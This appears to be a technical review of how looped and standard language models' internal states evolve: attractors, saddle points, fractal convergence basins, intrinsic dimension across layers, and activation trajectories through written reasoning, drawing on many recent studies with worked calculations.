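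Whether a trained language model settles depends largely on whether the loop receives the text again at every repetition. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four models for 128 repetitions. Huginn, a Llama model converted into a loop, and a model smaller than Huginn called Parcae quickly approached fixed points. Ouro, which receives the text only once, as its starting state, kept drifting.

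Part of the reason is that a residual stream carries over the old state, and with it the full difference between any two states. A loop that receives the text again at each step can shrink the old state without losing the text. To test this, Blayney and colleagues trained versions of Parcae with shrinking factors they set by hand. With a factor of 0.25, the model stayed stable far beyond the number of repetitions it had trained on, but with a factor of 1, the state kept growing and the predictions got worse.

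### Fixed points and orbits in a language model

Geiping and colleagues followed the state of individual tokens in Huginn through many repetitions of the block. Many tokens converged to a fixed point. Others, such as the "3" in a question about a 3-egg omelette, orbited, and a few drifted steadily in one direction. An orbit can also be an attractor if nearby states move towards it.

These exceptions are rare. Blayney and colleagues classified every token in a test set of school maths problems, and about 0.02 per cent failed to reach a fixed point. The share rose to 0.14 per cent with the long system prompt that Geiping and colleagues had used for their orbit plots. The exact figures depend on thresholds that Blayney's team chose by eye, but the exceptions stayed rare when the team tried other thresholds.

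Geiping and colleagues also restarted the loop from different random states and found the same fixed points, orbits and drifts each time. So Huginn has attractors in the strict sense, but apparently only one for each text, and the starting state doesn't determine which answer the model reaches.

Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, tested this more severely by adding noise to the starting state. In three models that receive the text at every repetition, including Huginn, noise fifty times as large as the state left the rates of refusals and broken answers unchanged, although the wording often differed. When the noise was only four times as large as the state, models that receive the text once wrote broken text or fluent text about something else, because the noise had destroyed their only copy of the prompt.

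### Rival answers in puzzle solvers

Competing attractors do appear in small looped networks that solve puzzles. These networks decode the state into a whole answer, such as a completed Sudoku grid, so an attractor can correspond to a right or wrong solution.

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, studied the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which solves 55 per cent of a set of very hard Sudokus. For one puzzle, they started the loop from many states on a plane containing a correct and an incorrect fixed point. A clear line divided the plane. States nearer the correct point reached it in one or two steps, while those nearer the incorrect point stayed around it for many steps or permanently.

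Under a fixed rule, a state that eventually leaves an incorrect point was never in that point's basin. Some of these traps must therefore be weaker than attractors, such as saddle points. The incorrect grids had few repeated digits, and moving in a straight line towards the correct state slightly increased the number of repeats at first.

Correct answers are not always fixed points either. On Sudokus with only one row or one cell missing, the same model kept a correct answer stable only about 75 per cent of the time. Training it on easier puzzles as well solved this problem.

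If the starting state matters, trying several should help. In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) trained a puzzle solver with random starting states and a little noise in the loop. It solved 86.4 per cent of the hard Sudokus with 16 iterations and 93.0 per cent with 64. Running it from 128 random starts and keeping the answer from the run that settled best raised this to 99.8 per cent.

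The gain from restarts could come from runs reaching different attractors or from some runs needing more time. A run can also settle on a wrong answer. This happened in a model trained without the random starts and noise, where choosing the best-settled run could therefore do worse than a majority vote.

### Mapping how long an answer takes

Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, mapped the effect of the starting state in much finer detail. They fixed a trained model and a puzzle, then chose a random state z₀ and two random perpendicular directions, u and v. They ran the loop from every point on a grid, usually 200 by 200:

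z(a, b) = z₀ + au + bv

The team switched off the noise in Huang and colleagues' model, so that the starting state alone determined the run. After each loop, they decoded the state into an answer. The convergence time is the number of loops until that answer stops changing. They then took a flat slice through the space of starting states and coloured each point by its convergence time. For Sudoku, that space has 97 × 512 = 49,664 dimensions.

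The main experiments paired four tasks with four architectures:

| Task | Model |
|---|---|
| Very hard Sudokus | Equilibrium Reasoner |
| Finding the shortest path through a 30 × 30 maze | Fixed-Point Reasoning Model |
| Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle | Parcae, with 140 million parameters, fine-tuned on this task |
| ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles | Tiny Recursive Model |

On harder puzzles, the slices became intricate, with fast and slow starting points mixed together at fine scales. To measure this, Lai and colleagues divided each slice into small boxes and computed the entropy of each box,

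S = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of starting points in the box with convergence time i. The average over all boxes is the basin entropy. A box in which every start takes eight loops has an entropy of 0. If half take eight loops and half take twelve, the entropy is ln 2, or 0.69. Four equally common times give 1.39.

Basin entropy rose strongly with the average number of loops in all four pairings, each with at least 300 slices. The pattern also held when the team used a different model for the mazes and for Countdown. Some of this correlation is unavoidable. If every run finishes within two loops, a box can contain only two different times, so its entropy can't exceed 0.69, while puzzles that take more loops allow more distinct times and therefore higher entropy.

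High entropy can also come from random speckle, so the team measured how detail changes with scale. They took pairs of starting points a distance ε apart and computed the share of pairs whose convergence times differ. Near a fractal boundary, this share is proportional to ε^α. For a smooth boundary α is 1, so halving the distance halves the share. If α is 0.2, halving the distance reduces it by only 13 per cent, and knowing the starting state much more accurately barely improves the forecast. Some models kept this fine structure as the team zoomed in, while others produced "slim fractals", whose boundaries look smoother at smaller scales.

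These maps mostly show how long the loop takes to reach one answer, and rarely which answer it reaches. Lai and colleagues excluded any slice in which fewer than 90 per cent of the starting points reached the model's final solution. Nearly all the points in the remaining slices therefore belong to the basin of a single solution, and the "basins" in the paper's title are regions with similar convergence times. Because of this exclusion, we can't use the statistics to estimate how often the starting state changes the answer. They also dropped slices in which more than 1 per cent of runs hit the loop limit, which probably removed some of the hardest puzzles.

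### Nearly correct answers as saddle points

To find out why runs from neighbouring starting points take such different times, Lai and colleagues plotted the paths of the states. Fast runs went almost directly to the solution. Slow runs first spent time in other regions, where the states decoded to nearly correct answers: Sudoku grids with a repeated digit, or maze routes that ran into a dead end.

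The team interprets these regions as saddle points. A state approaches one, stays nearby for a while and then leaves, and two runs that arrive close together can leave in different directions. In the toy example, the two directions lead to different attractors, but here both eventually lead to the same solution. Neighbouring runs therefore separate temporarily, as in a chaotic system, and then come together again, which physicists call transient chaos.

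The team measured the separation as the greatest distance between a run's decoded answer and those of its neighbours on the grid. This distance was larger on puzzles where the decoded answer changed more often. That fits the saddle explanation but is weak evidence for it, because runs that keep changing their answers tend to disagree with their neighbours whatever the cause.

A loop can also slow down where no fixed point remains. Kim (2026), in *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, trained tiny looped transformers to decide whether a number was positive or negative. In some of them, as the evidence against a decision grew, the stable fixed point for that decision merged with a saddle and both disappeared, but states still moved slowly through the region where they had been. The delay was proportional to 1/√ε, where ε is how far the evidence was past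 the point at which they disappeared. Some of the nearly correct answers could be slow regions of this kind rather than saddles, and one would need the Jacobian to tell which.

Slow oscillation around the solution itself is a less likely explanation. Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, found such oscillations in the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. When they removed the oscillating part of the state once, near the solution, the rest settled sooner but the decoded answer didn't change. Lai and colleagues stop counting when the answer stops changing, so their maps wouldn't show this kind of delay.

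### How wrong answers lose their stability during training

The clearest evidence for saddles comes from a small looped transformer that Lai and colleagues trained to solve eight linear equations in eight unknowns modulo 3. Each unknown is 0, 1 or 2, and an equation holds if both sides leave the same remainder after division by 3. For example, x = 2 and y = 1 solve x + 2y = 1, because the left side is 4, which leaves a remainder of 1. There are 3⁸ = 6,561 candidate answers.

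Early in training, the slices contained several basins, each surrounding a stable fixed point. Most of these points corresponded to wrong answers. The state moved smoothly to a nearby fixed point, and the convergence times showed no fractal pattern.

After about 150,000 training steps, the wrong answers abruptly lost their stability and became saddles, and runs began to converge to the correct answer instead. The share of correct answers, the basin entropy, and the number of unstable directions (counted from the eigenvalues of the Jacobian) all jumped. The starting state had previously determined which answer the loop reached, but now it mainly determined how long the loop took to reach the correct one.

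The team also computed finite-time Lyapunov exponents, which apply the measure from the first section to a limited number of loops and to each direction separately. For example, a difference that triples over five loops has an exponent of (ln 3)/5, or about 0.22. Before the change, all the exponents were negative, so small differences shrank in every direction. Afterwards, some were positive, even though the runs still ended at the same fixed point.

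Lai and colleagues then separated the unknowns that direct substitution can find from those that need several elimination steps. Only the harder unknowns had positive exponents. They conclude that the model became able to leave wrong answers when it learned multi-step reasoning, and that transient chaos is a side effect of this ability.

The timing supports this, but it doesn't show whether the instability makes solving possible or is a by-product of it. Repeating the experiment from other random initial weights would also help. Kim trained ten networks that differed only in their initial weights. All ten made every decision correctly, but their fixed points changed in different ways as the evidence grew.

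### What carries over to reasoning in written text

Lai and colleagues present transient chaos as a general reason models take longer on hard problems, but most of the systems they tested were small puzzle solvers. The only pretrained language model they tested was the 140-million-parameter Parcae, which they fine-tuned on a single puzzle with smaller steps per loop than in its original training.

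Larger looped language models behave differently. In six of the eight that Olszowiec and colleagues tested, the first loop settled 76 to 89 per cent of the tokens in an answer. The top token switched about as often during the loop on the hardest level of a set of maths problems as on the easiest. Huginn was a partial exception, as its switches on arithmetic rose from 1.3 to 1.7 per token when the numbers grew from one digit to three. A language model can spread a hard problem over many written tokens, which may be why each token needs so little looping.

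Most reasoning models do their extra work by writing more text rather than by looping. A wrong answer they write stays in the context and influences every later token, whereas a loop can overwrite it completely. The state also grows with each token, and sampling adds randomness. A wrong answer in the text therefore can't be a saddle point in the sense used above, even if the model eventually abandons it.

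*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) describes a similar pattern in written reasoning, where the correct answer is sometimes the most likely one, loses its lead and later regains it. These changes in answer probabilities don't identify a fixed point, although they resemble a detour past a saddle.

The experimental approach does carry over to text. One can start a model from many slightly different points and record separately which answer it reaches and how long it takes. Separating the two matters because a model that reasons at length is easily mistaken for one stuck in the basin of a wrong answer. In Lai and colleagues' slices, even the slow runs nearly always ended at the same solution as the fast ones.

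## Recorded activations across the layers of one forward pass

Researchers feed many prompts into a language model, save the activation after every layer and measure the shape of the resulting trajectories. They use this method because most language models have no loop that they could restart from different states. If trajectories from related prompts end up close together, that alone does not show that an attractor brought them there.

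### A common path through the layers

In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025) cut Henry David Thoreau's *Walden* into 50-token chunks and fed several thousand of them to GPT-2-medium, which has 24 layers and 1,024 dimensions. They recorded the trajectory through the layers of each chunk's last token, which the model uses to predict the next word.

To see any shape in 1,024 dimensions, they looked for the directions along which the activations differ most, known as principal components. They placed one layer's activations side by side as the columns of a matrix M and factored it as M = UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular directions, and the numbers in Σ, called singular values, measure how far the activations extend along each. (Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average activation first. The team skipped this step, so the first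 direction mostly reflects the average.)

Plotted along the leading directions, the trajectories formed a tight bundle around a curved path. To find how many directions the model needs, the team kept only the first K after each layer and compared the resulting prediction with the original. With K = 256, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two was about 10 per cent of that between predictions for unrelated chunks. The leading directions turn a little at every layer, so the model uses the whole space over the course of the layers. The team therefore describes the trajectories as following a curved surface of about 256 dimensions.

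They then approximated the step from layer t to a later layer t + τ by

x(t + τ) = U(t + τ) Λ U(t)ᵀ x(t) + w.

U(t)ᵀ expresses the activation in layer t's directions, Λ stretches each coordinate by the ratio of the two layers' singular values, and U(t + τ) rotates the result into the later layer's directions. The remainder w looked like Gaussian noise, with mean zero and a variance of about 0.64 exp(0.18(t + τ)) in every coordinate. Interpolating between layers turns this into a stochastic differential equation, which describes continuous movement with a random part. A linear classifier distinguished the extrapolated activations from the real ones with only 46 to 61 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50.

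Sarfati and colleagues emphasise how few parameters this takes. The noise needs only two, but each layer also needs its own rotation, which in 1,024 dimensions has about 524,000 free parameters. The noise stands for whatever the rotation and stretch miss, including the influence of earlier tokens. It isn't truly random, because the layers compute everything deterministically. The researchers suggest that a text's meaning lies in its individual deviations from the common path. If so, the common path is little help in predicting which answer the model will give.

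The control experiments support the same conclusion. Strings of random tokens followed a path very close to that of real text, although a classifier could separate the two at every layer. In an untrained GPT-2, the trajectories were straight and almost parallel, so training creates the common path. The trajectories also move apart from layer to layer, whereas states near an attractor move closer together. But activations also get longer with depth, so the angles between them need not widen in the same way.

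### What a rise and fall in dimension means

The figure of 256 is a count of straight directions. For a curved shape, this count can exceed the intrinsic dimension, which is the number of coordinates needed to describe a position on the shape. A circle, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of one but needs two straight directions.

Facco, d’Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, estimate it from the distances r₁ and r₂ between each point and its two nearest neighbours. The volume of a ball of radius r grows as rᵈ, so in many dimensions nearly all the room is close to the edge and the two neighbours are about equally far away. If the points are locally spread evenly, the share of points whose ratio μ = r₂/r₁ is at most a given value is

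F(μ) = 1 − μ⁻ᵈ, and therefore −ln(1 − F) = d ln μ.

In two dimensions, half the ratios exceed 1.41. In 20 dimensions, half exceed only 1.04. To estimate d, one sorts the ratios, plots −ln(1 − F) against ln μ, and fits a line through the origin. Here is the calculation for five points:

| Ratio μ | F | ln μ | −ln(1 − F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.2 | 0.095 | 0.223 |
| 1.30 | 0.4 | 0.262 | 0.511 |
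| 1.60 | 0.6 | 0.470 | 0.916 |
| 2.20 | 0.8 | 0.788 | 1.609 |
| 3.50 | 1.0 | 1.253 | infinite |

Without the last point, the slope is 2.02, so the points appear to lie on a surface. Facco and colleagues always drop the largest tenth of the ratios, because a few outliers can ruin the fit. On one 20-dimensional dataset, dropping them raised the estimate from 6 to 22. The estimate also depends on scale. A flat sheet with slight noise in other directions looks two-dimensional when the sample is sparse, but with enough points, the nearest neighbours are so close that the noise counts as extra dimensions.

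*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) applied this estimator and two related ones to 28 open-weight models answering multiple-choice questions. They recorded activations at the last token of each prompt, where the model must produce its answer letter. The estimates mostly fell between 5 and 37, in spaces of 768 to 4,096 dimensions. In the outputs of the feed-forward networks, the estimate rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. It changed more smoothly in the residual stream.

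Other work finds similar profiles. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the peak at about 19 to 22 in six models. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) finds a peak in the middle layers on ordinary Wikipedia text and, in some models, a second peak in the late layers.

Joshi and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the output layer to the residual stream after every layer, to see when the answer becomes decodable. On science and maths questions, accuracy always rose most sharply after the dimension peaked. On questions about cause and effect, accuracy rose as the dimension fell. They suggest that the model compresses its information just before it selects an answer, but they call the evidence correlational.

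Some of their other results fit this account less well. In arithmetic tasks, the larger models' accuracy began to rise after a low point in the dimension rather than a peak. Among models that beat the baseline, the dimension at the last layer didn't correlate with accuracy. A late fall in dimension may also have a simpler cause, since the last activation only has to distinguish between a few letters. The logit lens detects an answer only once it is in a form that the output layer can decode, so the model may have computed it earlier.

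The hump has a more basic problem. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, prove that the true dimension can't rise from one layer to the next. Their proof covers any Lipschitz map, meaning one that never stretches distances by more than some fixed factor. Such a map can bend or flatten a sheet but can't turn it into a solid. Strictly speaking, the true dimension is zero at every layer, because the finitely many possible prompts produce only isolated points.

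The estimators instead detect a change in relative distances. Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 Wikipedia texts through three models with about seven or eight billion parameters each. Neighbouring activations moved apart from layer to layer. In the early layers, near and far neighbours moved away at similar rates, which brought the ratios of their distances closer to 1 and raised the estimate. Later, the farther neighbours moved away slightly faster, and the estimate fell. This rise and fall closely matched a measure of how evenly the variance is spread over directions.

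Activations in these models were still moving apart as the estimated dimension fell, so a falling dimension doesn't mean that activations are converging. Doubling every distance between them would leave the estimate unchanged. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) raises another concern, that some measures of dimension may change when a network's internal coordinates change, even if its outputs stay the same.

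### From processing the context to forming a prediction

In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) combined recordings with interventions. They tested three models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, on 144 prompts of the form "Four months from March is", one for each combination of twelve intervals and twelve starting months.

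They steered the models in two ways. To change the input, they took the average activation for one starting month, subtracted the average for another and added the difference at the month's token. To change the output, they did the same at the last token, with averages for prompts that led to different answers. Changing the input shifted the answer mainly when they did it in the first two-thirds of the layers, and changing the output did so mainly in the last third. Two similar tasks, on days of the week and clock times, gave the same pattern.

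The switch shows where the information about the starting month is. Attention copies that information to the last token, and after that, changing the month's own token no longer affects the answer. The last token remains easy to steer in the late layers, so the switch doesn't show that the answer is already fixed or that the activation is trapped in a basin.

The two-thirds mark may also be specific to models of this size. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) trained a separate map at every layer to predict the next token, and tracked how the directions these maps used changed with depth. They found three phases in eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The middle phase grew in proportion to the number of layers in the model, while the first and last grew only slowly.

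Haim and McNamee also examined the directions and lengths of activations, using 1,000 Wikipedia sequences of each of several types. They measured effective dimension with the participation ratio,

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the variances along the principal directions. Three equal variances give 3, while variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 2. For the full stop at the end of each sequence, the ratio rose and fell within the early layers and then stayed steady. For tokens that differed between sequences, it often had several peaks. The position of a hump therefore depends on which tokens one records as well as on the model.

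For the differing tokens, the angle between two activations was unrelated to the difference between their predictions in the early layers but positively correlated with it in the late layers. Straight-line distance had no stable relationship with the predictions. Changing only the direction of the last token's activation in the late layers shifted the answer, while changing only its length had no such effect at any layer.

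Haim and McNamee explain this by writing the scores as W‖h‖ĥ, where ĥ is the direction of h and ‖h‖ its length. The direction determines the ranking of the tokens, and the length acts like an inverse temperature. But these models normalise the last activation before the output layer, so its original length doesn't affect the scores.

### Related prompts and ambiguous words

Of the four main studies here, *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (Pandey, Singh and Mahdid, 2026) makes the most direct case for attractors. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid fed 150 short prompts to GPT-2-small, TinyLlama and a small Qwen2.5 model, and generally averaged the activations of all the tokens in a prompt to get one trajectory per prompt.

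One of their measures is curvature, the angle between successive steps. If v⁽ˡ⁾ is the step into layer l, the curvature there is

κ⁽ˡ⁾ = arccos( v⁽ˡ⁾·v⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ / (‖v⁽ˡ⁾‖ ‖v⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾‖) ).

The angle between a step of (1, 0) and a following step of (1, 1) is 45 degrees, or 0.79 radians. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) uses a similar measure of curvature to capture local turns. It also measures how indirect the path is overall by dividing its total length by the straight-line distance between its ends. This ratio is 1.08 for the two steps above.

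Pandey and colleagues found an average curvature of 0.71 to 0.83 radians for prompts that required several steps of reasoning, compared with 0.27 to 0.31 for simple rewordings. The difference nearly vanished in untrained models. They suggest that curvature reflects the complexity of a task, but the two groups of prompts also differ in wording and grammar. A sharply turning path can end anywhere, so curvature isn't evidence for or against an attractor.

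Their evidence for attractors comes from a convergence index. For prompts in one category, such as animals or vehicles, it is

CI(l) = D_between(l) − D_within(l),

the average distance to prompts outside the category minus the average distance between prompts inside it. The team first scaled all activations to length 1, so no distance could exceed 2. The index was near zero in the early layers and rose from about the middle, peaking at 0.41 in GPT-2, 0.53 in Qwen2.5 and 0.58 in TinyLlama. With random category labels, the peak was only 0.02 or 0.03.

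The random labels show that the categories are real groups, but the index can rise without convergence within categories. Suppose that between an early layer and a later one, the average distance within a category grows from 0.5 to 0.7, and the average distance between categories grows from 0.6 to 1.2. The index rises from 0.1 to 0.5, even though prompts in the same category have moved further apart.

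Shuffling the order of the layers removed the steady rise, but it would do this to any quantity that changes steadily with depth. Shuffling can't affect the peak, because each layer's index is computed only from that layer's activations.

The team also placed 15 ambiguous words in two contexts each, such as "river bank" and "savings bank". Each word's two trajectories began to separate at 20 to 25 per cent of the model's depth, and by the last layer the distance between them had grown about fivefold. The trajectories of unambiguous control words hardly separated. The team interprets this as gradual commitment to one meaning. However, the caption to the figure showing the split refers to "mock data", so this result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

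A larger study, *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026), found a different pattern. It compared about 250 pairs of sentences in each of three models, including GPT-2-small. The activations for the same word in two contexts were furthest apart in the middle layers, then moved partly back together in the final layers, where the predictions differed most.

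Some of the example sentences put the clue after the ambiguous word, as in "The bank of the river was muddy". The activation at "bank" can't reflect the later word "river", so part of the difference must come from the other words before "bank". This makes the findings about word meaning harder to interpret, but activations can still approach each other while their predictions diverge.

The vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) point in almost the same direction but can produce opposite predictions. If the output layer scores token A above token B by five times the second number, the first vector makes A 148 times as likely as B, and the second reverses those odds. Scott and colleagues swapped activations between contexts and found that the predictions moved towards the context the activation came from, which confirmed that the small differences in late layers matter. This has to happen at the last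 layer, because the prediction depends only on that activation.

This is compatible with Haim and McNamee's finding that, within a late layer, pairs separated by wider angles differ more in their predictions. Scott and colleagues compared different layers, and the same angle can matter much more in a late layer than in an early one.

### Why closeness doesn't establish an attractor

Even if related activations do move closer together over several layers, this doesn't show convergence under one repeated rule, because the layers have different weights. Suppose two states are the single numbers 1 and 3, and the first layer applies x → 0.1x + 4. The states become 4.1 and 4.3. If the model repeated this layer, both would converge to an attractor at about 4.44. But the second layer applies x → 10x − 40, which returns the states to 1 and 3. This layer has the same fixed point but repels states from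 it. Someone who recorded activations only after the first layer would see the two states move closer together, as if settling into a basin, although the next layer moves them apart again.

The tube that Mudarisov and colleagues describe suits ordinary transformers better because it allows a separate set of low-loss states at every layer. Most recordings keep only the last token's activations or an average across tokens, but summing the diagonal entries of the curvature matrix K for a single token gives a score for how sensitive the prediction is to that token.

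Recordings also can't show whether an activation would return to its cluster after being perturbed. The perturbation experiments in a later section test this.

Plots of trajectories can show false clusters. Researchers often draw them with t-SNE or UMAP, which arrange points on a page so that neighbours in the original space tend to stay neighbours. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) gives an example in which the plot shows two clear clusters although the original points are all nearly the same distance apart. Repeating the plot doesn't always expose the problem. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) found that clusters in some datasets changed from run to run, while other plots were extremely stable even though they were fitting noise. Pandey and colleagues checked their plots with three methods, using three random seeds for each, but these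 checks don't rule out false clusters. Their numerical results don't depend on the plots.

Principal components can create apparent structure too. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, took 1,000 random steps in 10,000 dimensions. Along the k-th principal component, the position after t of n steps was proportional to cos(πkt/n). The first two components therefore trace a smooth parabola, whose lowest point looks like a change of course. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), a study of models during training, warns against interpreting such turning points and accepts one only because a separate measure of the loss supports it. Comparing trained and untrained models also helps. The paths in Sarfati and colleagues' untrained GPT-2 are straight, which suggests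 that the curve in the trained model isn't just a product of the projection.

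## Recorded activations across the tokens of a reasoning text

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought that can run to thousands of tokens. Researchers record the path of the model's activations across these tokens. This path fits the idea of an attractor better than the path across layers does, because the model applies the same rule at every token.

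### How a written argument becomes a curve

Plotting every token gives a jagged path, because a comma, a digit and a verb have very different activations wherever they appear in an argument. Jaca and colleagues used windows of sixteen activations for a similar reason. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, instead average the last layer's activations over all the tokens in each step of an argument, so an argument with ten steps becomes a curve with ten points.

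The position at step t is the point yₜ itself, and the velocity is the difference between successive points, yₜ₊₁ − yₜ. For curvature, they draw the circle through three successive points and take one divided by its radius. This is the Menger curvature, which also equals

κ = 4 × (area of the triangle) / (product of its three sides).

Suppose the points are (0, 0), (3, 4) and (6, 0). The velocities are (3, 4) and (3, −4). The triangle has sides of 5, 5 and 6 and an area of 12, so the Menger curvature is 48/150, or 0.32. If every coordinate doubles, the curvature falls to 0.16, but the turning angle stays the same. Pandey and colleagues used the turning angle as their curvature, so their figures aren't comparable with Menger curvatures.

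### Separating logical form from topic

Zhou and colleagues wanted to know which features of a text these quantities reflect. They used GPT-5 to write arguments with 30 logical structures of 8 to 16 steps each, on 20 topics and in four languages, which gave 2,430 texts. They then fed the texts to six models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and measured how similar the curves were when the texts shared a logical structure, a topic or a language. These are the results for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters (cosine similarity for position and velocity, correlation for curvature):

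| What the texts share | Position | Velocity | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical structure | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Topic | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Language | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

Position mostly reflects the language, while velocity and curvature depend more on the logical structure. The other models showed much the same pattern. When the team shuffled the steps of each argument, the similarities in velocity and curvature fell to 0.04 or less, but the similarities in position hardly changed.

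They conclude that logic controls the velocity of the curve, but wording and step length could be a simpler explanation. Arguments with the same structure probably have words such as "if" and "therefore" in the same places, and steps of similar length, and averaging over a step would pick up both. Shuffling doesn't rule this out, because it also moves those words and lengths to different places. Even for texts with the same structure, the velocity similarity is only 0.17, so most of the movement depends on something else.

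*Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) criticises the analysis as largely theoretical and focused on idealised logic. The models also read these arguments rather than writing them, so Zhou and colleagues make no claim about how the curves relate to correct answers.

### A region for each step

In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) recorded activations while models wrote their own solutions to problems, mostly from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. They compared three versions of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1: the base model, a version trained to follow instructions, and one trained on reasoning texts from the model DeepSeek-R1. The prompt asked for numbered steps, and the team saved the activation at the token just before each "Step" marker and just before the final-answer marker.

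They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of an activation's numbers. Each probe was trained to detect activations from just before one particular step. The probes identified step 1 with more than 99 per cent accuracy at every layer, and step 2 from the second layer onwards. For step 5, accuracy was 58 to 77 per cent at the earliest layer and passed 90 per cent after the sixth.

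The base model already had these regions, and probes trained on one version mostly worked on the others with over 90 per cent accuracy, so reasoning training doesn't seem to create them. Its main effect was to make the point before the final answer recognisable at the earliest layer, with 99 per cent accuracy compared with 93 in the base model. Sun and colleagues describe this as faster convergence towards a region where reasoning ends. But an activation at that depth reflects little more than its own token, so the higher accuracy may only mean that the reasoning version writes a different token, such as a line break, before its answers. Step 1 is similarly easy to recognise because it follows a prompt that ends the same way for every question.

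With shuffled step labels, the probes were right only 59 per cent of the time. This is a weak baseline, because the training gave extra weight to the rarer "yes" cases, so a probe that had learned nothing would still often predict "yes". If six kinds of position are equally common, a probe that always predicts "no" is right 83 per cent of the time. The accuracies near 99 per cent are well above that. When the model could choose its own format, the probes were right between 83 and 93 per cent of the time, which is less impressive.

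Each step has its own region, but the activations pass through these regions in order and leave each one, so the regions aren't attractors. The same pattern would appear if the model only kept track of how far it had got.

### Predicting whether the answer will be right

Sun and colleagues next compared correct and incorrect solutions. Between steps 1 and 2, the activations moved about 170 units in both groups. From the last step to the answer marker, they moved 115 units in correct solutions and 102 in incorrect ones. In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026), a reasoning model's activations also changed more near the end of correct texts than of incorrect ones. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) reports that failed runs on multi-turn tasks reversed direction and settled too early.

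Sun and colleagues turned this into a prediction by training a classifier on recorded solutions and testing it on new questions. They report its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen correct solution higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. Averaged over layers, it was 0.63 with features from the first two steps and 0.83 with features from the end of the solution. The highest AUC with the end features was 0.87, at layer 29.

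The team compared the late features with two simpler predictors, using the best layer for each and averaging over three training runs:

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Number of steps | 0.649 |
| Next-token probabilities at the step boundaries, from the logit lens | 0.765 |
| Late trajectory | 0.852 |
| Late trajectory, with lengths balanced between correct and incorrect solutions | 0.847 |

The activations therefore contain information about correctness that isn't in the step count or these probabilities. A classifier that used only the last activation before the answer marker, compressed in the same way, scored 0.859, so the path to that activation added nothing measurable. Sun and colleagues' own figures thus don't support their suggestion that correctness depends on how the model reaches its final state as well as on the state itself.

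The late features include the activation just before the answer marker. By then the model has usually written the result of its last calculation, so the classifier may be detecting an error already in the text. The resampling experiments in a later section measure more directly when an answer is settled.

How well the prediction works depends heavily on the kind of text. A classifier trained on GSM8K scored 0.73 on harder maths problems and 0.64 on general-knowledge questions. It scored only 0.60 on free-format GSM8K solutions, although the questions came from the same dataset. Most of what the classifier learned doesn't carry over to solutions laid out differently.

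### How length distorts the shape

A confound is a third factor that affects both things one is comparing. The clearest example in this field is text length. Models write more on hard problems, and many measures of a curve's shape change with the number of points even if the movement stays the same.

One such measure is directness, the straight-line distance between the ends of a path divided by the length of the path. In the three-point example it is 6/10, or 0.6. If a path takes N steps of length 1 in independent random directions, its length is N and its ends are about √N apart, so its directness is about 1/√N. Making such a path four times as long therefore cuts its directness by about half.

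Suppose that an easy problem and a hard one give these invented values:

| Problem | Steps | Directness expected from length alone | Measured directness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Hard | 400 | 0.05 | 0.07 | +0.02 |

After correction for length, the model's path is more direct on the hard problem than on the easier one, although it appears less direct in the raw figures.

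*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) reports this reversal in real models. The team matched six reasoning models with ordinary instruction-following models from the same families and gave them all 500 programming problems, 500 maths problems and 500 logic puzzles about whether a set of conditions could all be true together. They ran each problem five times and recorded activations at every tenth token in five layers.

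They estimated difficulty from the results of 32 models, using a formula from educational testing called the Rasch model:

P(model j solves problem i) = 1 / (1 + exp(bᵢ − θⱼ)),

where b is a problem's difficulty and θ a model's ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and one whose ability is one unit higher succeeds 73 per cent of the time. To remove the effect of length, they fitted

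D = β₀ + β₁ log N + ε

for each model and layer, where D is the average directness on a problem and N the average number of tokens. The remainder ε is the part of directness that length doesn't explain, and they computed its rank correlation with difficulty.

For reasoning models on programming problems, the median correlation between difficulty and raw directness was −0.73. After correction it was +0.41. The corrected medians for all three kinds of problem were:

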